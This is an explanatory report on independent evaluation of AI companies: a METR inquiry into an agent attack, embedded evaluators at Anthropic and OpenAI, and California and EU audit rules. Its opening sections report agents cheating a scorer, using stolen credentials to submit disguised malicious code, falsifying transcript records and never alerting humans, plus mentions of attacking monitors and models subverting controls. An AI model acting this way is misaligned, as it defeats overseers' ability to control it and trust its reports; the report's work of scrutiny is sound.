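These assistants made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The assistants also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the assistant did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that Sol had lied to them, but were not confident that they would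 have noticed if it had.

Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* thought this method would fail badly if the models were working together against their overseers. One asked whether the team could have used another company's model. That would have been a sensible precaution, because a different model would be less likely to have the same biases as Sol, but it would also have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor, unless the team ran an openly available model on OpenAI's own computers.

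### What the inquiry established

Despite these limits, the inquiry produced a detailed account of the attack. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had started looking for ways to cheat because their exercises were impossible, a fault that ExploitGym's creators estimate affects 30–40% of the target programs. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags, but they did not submit them because they believed the scoring system would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer had no such check, so the agents could have cheated without the attack.

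According to The Decoder, OpenAI initially said that the agents wanted to steal solutions. METR found that most instead seemed to want information about the scorer. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, Sol classified about 60 as mainly seeking this information and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully and considered the two motives hard to separate. The message counts are more reliable because they came mostly from simple text searches.

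Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task, and a few held back from particular actions, but none tried to alert a human. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records of commands, though all the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Future investigators who rely on transcripts will need to know whether the agents could edit them.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private report had contained more than 100, and it removed details about how the main model was trained. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. The two sides exchanged drafts until two days before publication, and METR also changed the structure, emphasis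 and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

One LessWrong commenter argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. Another thought the report was much better than having only the company's version. Both have a point, since OpenAI controlled the questions and the dates, but within those limits the investigators found a serious gap in the company's evidence and persuaded it to supply more.

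### Why companies limit access

Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A competitor could learn from details of how a model was trained, and a thief could do more damage with a version without safeguards. Records of real use may contain customers' private data. Even the Hugging Face transcripts included stolen credentials and the names of other companies that nobody had publicly connected with the attack. METR accepts that developers should be able to share technical details in confidence and considers it reasonable for them to check reports for trade secrets.

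These reasons justify limiting what evaluators publish better than they justify limiting what evaluators may examine under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI showed the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but limited what they could quote. It could have let them investigate its safeguards under the same terms, although that would have taken longer and required more help from staff already busy with the incident.

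Outside tests also benefit the companies. OpenAI says they protect it against blind spots and against confirming its own beliefs, and it improved its work in response to both the gpt-oss reviewers and the Hugging Face investigators. But a company that invites outsiders risks bad publicity that a more secretive rival avoids. METR says it worried during the Hugging Face inquiry that a report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after the next serious incident, and that this influenced its decisions about drafting and redactions.

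## Evaluators who work inside AI companies

The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and could read only what the company gave them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices for longer, using company equipment. Both companies call this embedding, but the terms of the two arrangements differ a great deal.

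### The case for embedding

Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. A model may be most dangerous while only the company is using it, when it could start a rogue deployment or tamper with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and a tester can't learn about those procedures by questioning the model. METR had made a similar case for deep access in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

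METR reports that one of its staff, working inside Anthropic, spent three weeks attacking part of the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, done with a Redwood Research employee, that also found new weaknesses. Nobody compared these results with those of testers outside the companies, so the exercises don't show how many of the flaws could be found only from inside.

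Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in an essay on 12 September. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match the commitment and spoke of "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers often give software makers the same opportunity, though a long delay would leave the public relying on outdated information.

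Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedding evaluators might "not amount to much" if they lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight. In mid-October METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, allow timely publication, and disclose any redactions or limits on access. METR's proposal for assessing a model's alignment went further, ideally giving outside researchers about the same access to infrastructure and code, including training code, as an employee studying the same question.

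### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

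Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content. These terms are a clear improvement on those for METR's evaluation of Sol, which would have let OpenAI block some conclusions.

The terms were apparently hard to negotiate. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Another said the information that companies most want to protect can also be relevant to a model's risks.

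A competitor would like to know a model's architecture, for example, but an evaluator might need to know whether a new design lets the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, since that would make written reasoning less useful for monitoring. METR can presumably learn something about this from the model's behaviour, though less reliably than from the design. The companies also have some reason to be cautious. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believed that nobody had obtained sensitive information.

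METR is the only evaluator with these rights. Anthropic is building a system with three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights afterwards. Until then, silence from SecureBio could mean that it found nothing, that it hasn't finished or that Anthropic refused permission. Readers who hear that Anthropic has "independent evaluators" therefore need to know which tier those evaluators are in.

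METR published two reviews of the same risk report soon after the announcement. The one on misalignment appeared on 20 October, so METR had probably done much of the work before the embedding was announced. The other, on the risks of automating AI research, appeared on 5 November.

Redactions could matter especially in assessments of automated research. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a recent report that Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly has raised concern about how close leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. Evidence for such a speed-up would include how Anthropic trains its models and how much each improvement saved, the details a rival would most like to see. If Anthropic removed them, METR could use its right to object to alert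 readers that something important was missing, but readers would still have little means of checking the evaluator's estimate.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House accord on AI.

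Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, a much larger effort than the Hugging Face inquiry, which took about 18 person-days on site. The team's task is to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on their successors. It will examine four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that tests designed to provoke subversion fail to do so, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt.

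For its safety assessment at OpenAI, Apollo can see relevant code and data, read models' reasoning from training and query versions saved partway through. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

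Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will study whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. The lab's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, as well as selected tests, many past transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. The lab hopes for broader access in a second assessment in early 2027.

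The agreement prevents Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, so the public won't learn what it finds about the models that nobody outside OpenAI can test. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them. The restriction goes further than the redacted public reports that Brundage and colleagues proposed, because it excludes a whole class of models.

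METR's part was less settled. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it "intends" to conduct two assessments with METR. In the first, METR would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR would set its own priorities there and could sample saved models, transcripts and monitoring records. The second would test OpenAI's monitoring again.

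Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its researchers will analyse the internals of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly turned down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent check on the company. For the same reason, ISO/IEC 17065 bars certifiers from consulting for their clients.

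### The terms side by side

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Material relevant to four agreed claims | Selected models, tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company can hold back | Customer data, privileged material and model architecture | Material it can't share for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Anything beyond the agreed material; OpenAI decides on further requests |
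| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk freely | Staff OpenAI has selected; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Control over findings | No veto | Apollo reaches its own conclusions, with limits on what staff tell it | Transluce has editorial control, but can't publish on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
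| Right to discuss the limits | May dispute redactions publicly | May explain how redactions and missing evidence affect its conclusions | Will report refused requests, and may say if redactions affected its conclusions |

METR can start from nearly everything the risk teams see, with a short list of exclusions, while Apollo and Transluce start from a list of what OpenAI has agreed to share. This difference probably matters more than the number of staff or weeks, because evaluators can't ask for a record without knowing it exists. The Hugging Face investigators learned from the agents' message board that transcripts were missing, but other evaluators may have no such clue.

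Apollo's terms still contain an important safeguard that it calls "meta-transparency", the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If Apollo could not assess one of its four claims, it could say so instead of leaving readers to assume that the claim had passed. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused. By contrast, the terms of OpenAI's 2025 contracts were confidential.

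The rules on conversations are more restrictive. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Employees can be wrong, so this rule protects OpenAI from having office rumours published. But Apollo may need further access to establish the point independently, and OpenAI controls that access too. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

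### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's reply

Critics compared the programme with what Altman had said in September. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI said in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

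Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. In an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, she said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who isn't on the approved list gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

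That last rule is a serious weakness. Employees sharing routine information lose little if the company knows about the conversation, but someone who wants to report that a manager ignored a warning may stay silent. OpenAI's agreement to confirm or deny statements doesn't help if employees are afraid to make them, but METR's October proposal for private interviews would help.

Mother Jones complained that OpenAI could give each assessor different terms, and concluded that a truly independent investigation would not give the company so much control. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to check its interpretation, but the assessors' announcements confirm most of the restrictions it describes. Different terms can be sensible, since someone studying training needs different records from someone testing a monitor. But they make the assessments harder to compare,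 and would let a company give the best access to the evaluator it found most agreeable.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The lack of a standard is a good reason to begin with pilots, but Altman didn't mention standards when he made his promise. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for voluntarily choosing capable evaluators but concludes that it hadn't met Altman's commitment, which seems a fair judgment.

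### The dismissal of three safety employees

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. They later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

After OpenAI announced its four assessors, Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had employee-level access instead of being hired for a specific job. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to quietly abandon. Korbak knew how OpenAI had worked with outsiders, but he had also just lost his job there. His description of the assessors' limited access is easier to verify than his claim about the company's motives.

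Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings expose the risks of self-policing. The opinion piece appeared within days of the firings. The firings alone don't prove that OpenAI punished anyone for supporting outside scrutiny. But whatever OpenAI's reasons, the firings could discourage other employees from speaking to an embedded evaluator, particularly if the company has to know about the conversation.

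### What happened to examiners inside banks

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the US practice of stationing government examiners in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure, while six people would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic and hoped other companies would do the same. Suzu Labs and Black Hills both sell security services, and neither man offered evidence about how many evaluators would be enough.

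Bank examiners' experience points to a harder problem than the number of evaluators. Examiners had broad powers to inspect the biggest New York banks before the 2008 financial crisis, but they didn't stop the banks from taking disastrous risks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its failings. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*, based largely on staff interviews, described employees who were afraid to contradict their superiors, weakened their findings in seeking consensus, and deferred too much to banks. One interviewee said he had seen supervisors begin to share the outlook of the firms they supervised, a process known as "capture", within three weeks.

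Beim urged the New York Fed to hire people who would speak up. Carmen Segarra joined in 2011 and helped supervise Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and says her superiors pressed her to change that finding before dismissing her in 2012. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on them in 2014. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over the finding. A court rejected her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whether her account was true.

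Interviews and one examiner's recordings can show that supervisors sometimes deferred to banks, but not how often they did or how much harm it did. Closer supervision also appears to help. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared banks of similar size that received different amounts of attention because of their rank within their Federal Reserve district. Banks that received more attention held safer loans and were no less profitable. So a supervisor who is sometimes too deferential may still be much better than none.

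Someone also has to make the bank fix the problems that supervisors find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had not done enough to make sure the bank fixed its problems quickly.

Embedded AI evaluators have weaker powers than bank examiners. A bank can't choose its examiners, send them home or negotiate which records they may see, and a bad rating can restrict its business. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators, whose main power is to publish. An evaluator who hopes for a second pilot therefore has a reason to defer that a government examiner doesn't have. Money is less of a problem for METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but METR still needs a company's permission to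 return.

Publication is also the evaluators' main advantage. Examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential, so outsiders can't see when a finding has become milder. METR can publish its conclusions and complain about redactions at Anthropic, so other researchers have a chance to notice if it defers too much to the company. That protection is weaker for SecureBio, which needs approval to publish, and for Transluce's work on internal-only models. Rotating the evaluators might also help, although each new team would need time to learn the company's systems.

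### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve parts on its behalf. The people who did this work on Boeing's 737 MAX were on Boeing's payroll and had insiders' knowledge and access.

MCAS was software on the aircraft that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing originally designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, when it could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated. A single faulty sensor could make it activate repeatedly.

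The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that its key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

Some reviewers also reported being under pressure. A 2020 report by the transportation committee of the House of Representatives cites a 2016 Boeing survey of its authorised employees, in which 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey relied on employees' own perceptions and didn't link the pressure to particular approvals, so it can't show that pressure caused the failure to communicate the change to MCAS.

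METR's staff are in a better position than Boeing's reviewers because Anthropic doesn't employ them or decide their promotions. They also don't approve models on a government's behalf, so a mistake by METR wouldn't release a model that the law would otherwise have blocked. However, METR can't stop the release of a model it considers unsafe.

The MCAS change is a closer parallel than the conflict of interest. A company can give an evaluator accurate information and then change the system, and the evaluator may never learn that its earlier judgement no longer applies. AI companies change their models and safeguards much more often than Boeing changes an aircraft. METR's broad access at Anthropic gives it a chance to notice such changes, if six people can keep up. Apollo's access at OpenAI covers agreed models and periods, so a later change could fall outside it unless OpenAI tells Apollo or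 extends the agreement.

In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes by requiring the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and by prohibiting managers from interfering with their work. OpenAI itself approves the people Transluce sends. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are reasonable concerns, but no regulator has a say in whom it turns away.

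## Laws and proposals for accrediting AI evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the evaluators who now work in their offices, and no public authority had to approve them. In September 2026 California enacted two laws that begin to regulate the profession. Under one, the state will identify evaluators it considers competent, and under the other it will list everyone who sells certain kinds of AI audit. Neither law requires AI companies to give evaluators access.

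### California's two laws

SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organisation" for AI auditors with proven expertise in assessing risk. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 2028 to publish criteria for granting it. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and are free from control by the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending an organisation's status, for instance after a misleading audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

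The company being assessed may pay the evaluator at market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This rules out paying for a pass, but an evaluator can still hope that a lenient report will bring more work.

The scheme is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Companies can release models in California without hiring a verification organisation, and those that hire one decide how much to show it. Each organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but it does not have to report what it found at any company.

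CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill offered companies more legal protection. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Lawmakers removed this clause. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant in court but not conclusive. The change protects victims of wrongly certified models, whose cases the presumption would have weakened. It probably also removed the best reason for a company to volunteer.

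The other law, AB 1405, is compulsory, but only for auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without joining a public registry. The law defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). California already requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so a review of whether a company follows its framework would probably count, but a test of whether a model can write attack code probably would not.

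To join the registry, an auditor submits a short description of its services, the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. No assessor visits the auditor or watches it work, so registration is not accreditation in the sense used for testing labs. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement, but auditors must display their registration numbers in their advertising, and customers may mistake the numbers for an endorsement.

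The rules of conduct are more substantial. Auditors can't review a system they helped to build. Anyone who worked in the relevant part of the company must wait 12 months before auditing it, and auditors can't seek a job there during the audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from joining the company for a year afterwards, but the final law does not. Dropping that ban weakens the rules, because an auditor who hopes to be hired soon after the audit has a reason to please the company. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists such job moves among the threats to assessors' independence, along with shares that assessors may still hold in a former employer.

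AB 1405 also requires every audit report to describe "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access". A similar rule for voting-machine labs would have required Ciber to explain which tests it had not run. But the auditor does not have to give the report to anyone except the company, so a company that restricted access may be the only reader who learns about the gap.

The agency can investigate auditors after a complaint, but the law does not provide for routine inspections. The law protects auditors' employees who report misconduct. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

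### What California may require next

Later in September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the agency to work faster. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the agency must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the registry by 1 December 2027. Newsom also asked for advice on stronger measures. One, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, would require leading AI companies to have a verification organisation on site.

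The agency responded in November with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. It drew on advice from four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who has long argued for licensing private evaluators. Under the proposal, the state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed evaluators would turn the standards into test procedures, have "sufficient" access to models and give regulators their unredacted findings.

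These proposals would fix several weaknesses in the September laws. Companies could no longer refuse testing or withhold bad results from the state. The report would also let regulators halt a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could then challenge the order in court. How well the proposals work would depend largely on who decides how much access is sufficient.

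The report is less firm about who should choose the evaluator, recommending that California consider having officials assign the work, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, the same article reports. If California required audits but still let companies choose their auditors, it would create something like Chile's market for vehicle inspections, where pass rates rose once drivers could switch to another inspection station.

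None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he did not mention licensing auditors in his statement. The recommendations also cover only catastrophic risks, not harms such as discrimination or damage to users' mental health, although some of their co-authors argue that auditors trained to assess catastrophic risks could later assess other harms.

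### Europe, Illinois and Washington

The EU's AI Act relies on notified bodies, like those that certify medical devices, but only for some high-risk uses of AI, such as certain biometric systems. Many providers of other high-risk systems assess their own products. Where the Act requires a notified body, the provider chooses it.

Annex VII of the Act lets these bodies examine the data used to train and test a system and, if they still can't reach a verdict, demand access to the trained model and its parameters. TÜV Rheinland also had broad rights at PIP's factory but left many unused. Applicants must declare that they have not made the same application to another notified body, and a body that refuses a certificate must tell the others, so a maker can't quietly apply to several and use the one that passes it. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in July 2026 delayed the duties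 for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

Notified bodies do not certify general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies that make the most powerful of these models can choose to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Koivula and Tlaie point out that the Code specifies when independent assessments are required. A signatory can go without one if its model is similar to one already known to be safe, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The second exception is practical while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help the profession grow. The European Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself and request access to it, including its source code.

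In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, a firmer commitment than SB 813's voluntary scheme. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would require AI testing. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Republican congressman Jay Obernolte supports the bill and that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called in September for a committee vote. The bill had not become law by October, and MLex (2026) described federal AI legislation as stalled in September.

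President Trump and six technology companies instead signed a White House accord on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company would not be penalized for ignoring it, though it would be embarrassed.

The table compares the Californian and European schemes as they stood in early December 2026.

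| | SB 813 | AB 1405 | California's November proposals | EU notified bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, in effect from January 2027 | Law, with registration compulsory from 2029 | Recommendations only | Law, but the main duties start in December 2027 or later |
| Who accredits the evaluator | A state agency | Nobody; auditors register | The state, by licence | National authorities |
| Who chooses and pays | The company | The company | The company pays; the state might choose | The company |
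| Access the evaluator can demand | None | None, but the report must describe gaps | "Sufficient" access to models | Data and documents, and the model as a last resort |
| Who learns the results | Up to the company and the evaluator | The company | The company and state regulators | The company; authorities and other notified bodies learn of refusals |
| Who checks the evaluator | The agency, which can end its status | The agency, after a complaint | The state, which can revoke the licence | National authorities |
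| Liability for a false pass | No new liability | No new liability, though misconduct can lead to removal | Possible loss of licence | Depends on national law; the body must normally be insured |

Under most of these schemes, a careless evaluator can expect at worst to lose its licence or registration. The French judgments against TÜV Rheinland show that courts can go further under ordinary law, but that doing so can take more than a decade.

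### The argument over licensed private evaluators

SB 813 draws on the idea of "regulatory markets" for AI, which Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023. They argued that legislators lack the specialised knowledge to write good technical rules, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to voters. Under their plan, the government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods.

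Andrew Freedman leads Fathom, a non-profit that promotes a similar scheme. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the Californian bill. Freedman argues that independent evaluators working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Elected officials would still decide how much risk to accept, but the evaluators would measure it.

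The policy analyst Keller Scholl criticises this plan in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. As he describes Fathom's version, developers would join voluntarily and receive partial protection from lawsuits, and an evaluator would lose its licence if the companies it certified missed the government's safety targets. Scholl expects evaluators to apply the minimum standard and compete on speed and price, because stricter evaluators would lose clients. He compares them with the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were also licensed and lost business if they refused to give a good rating.

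Scholl also doubts that the threat of punishment would keep evaluators honest. The penalties for bad credit ratings came years after the profits. Regulators fined the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, only $745,000. Arthur Andersen lost its clients after Enron, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. Customers may not demand strict evaluators either. Unlike someone buying a building, who wants it to survive a fire, someone buying an AI service may not be harmed if the model helps a stranger attack a power grid.

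This last point matters most for AI. Concern for its reputation can keep a certifier careful when its mistakes hurt the people who rely on its certificates. When the mistakes hurt other people, the developer, the buyer and the evaluator may all be content with an easy pass. Outcome-based targets have a related weakness when the outcome is a rare disaster. An evaluator could be careless for years without any of its clients causing one, and the government would have grounds to revoke its licence only after a disaster had happened.

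Part of this criticism does not apply to Hadfield and Clark's version. Scholl acknowledges that their private regulators, unlike Fathom's, could impose real penalties on AI companies. The November recommendations, on which Hadfield advised, also go well beyond a voluntary market, with compulsory testing, state standards and possible assignment by officials.

Scholl argues that assigning evaluators at random would remove the lenient evaluator's advantage, but also the competition that was supposed to produce better tests. Random assignment would not necessarily end that competition. In Gujarat, auditors could not compete for clients, but in the second year they earned more if their readings matched a second engineer's. AI evaluators could similarly compete to find flaws that others had missed. Scoring them is the harder problem, because nobody can measure a model's tendency to deceive as easily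 as the smoke from a chimney.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assembly member behind AB 1405, thinks strong requirements would prevent companies from testing for show. Both could be right. A company can satisfy a law that only requires it to "have an audit" with a weak one, but it would find that harder if the law specified the evidence the auditor must see.

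### Levels of assurance and an auditor of auditors

The four levels that Brundage and colleagues define, which they call AI Assurance Levels, could supply such a specification:

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How a particular system behaves, if the company's statements are true | The best current practice, and a suggested minimum for all leading developers |
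| 2 | How the company manages its risks more broadly, with less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | How the whole company manages its risks, with few assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

California's laws contain nothing comparable. A developer could hire a state-approved organisation for a level 1 assessment and truthfully advertise that an independent expert had examined its model. Few customers would know that such an assessment can't detect deliberate concealment. Customers would learn more from a certificate if the law required level 2 assessments, or at least made evaluators print the level on it.

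The paper also recommends that a conclusion state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change. A new safeguard, a modified model or a serious incident could then trigger another review, while automated checks detected smaller changes. This would help with the problem regulators faced when Boeing altered MCAS after they had learned how it worked. It would also create a lot of work, since AI companies constantly update their systems and somebody has to decide which updates matter.

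Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit to supervise the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees financial auditors in America. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Auditors would use standard contracts so that companies couldn't shop for favourable terms. People moving between companies and auditors would have to wait before starting the new job, whichever way they moved. This rule is stricter than AB 1405, which restricts only people moving from a company to an auditor.

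A body that supervises AI evaluators would need its own right to see confidential evidence. If an evaluator's contract prevents it from sharing transcripts or test results, the supervisor can check the evaluator's paperwork but not its conclusions. The supervisor also couldn't repeat any tests unless the AI company had to give it access too. The paper recommends deep access for auditors, and its proposal would be considerably stronger if it gave their supervisors the same right.

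The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the product tester UL Solutions, all of which could benefit from more demand for audits. Not all contributors endorsed every claim. Their interest doesn't make the plan wrong, but regulators should look for evidence from people who wouldn't gain work from it.

### Pooled money and government testers

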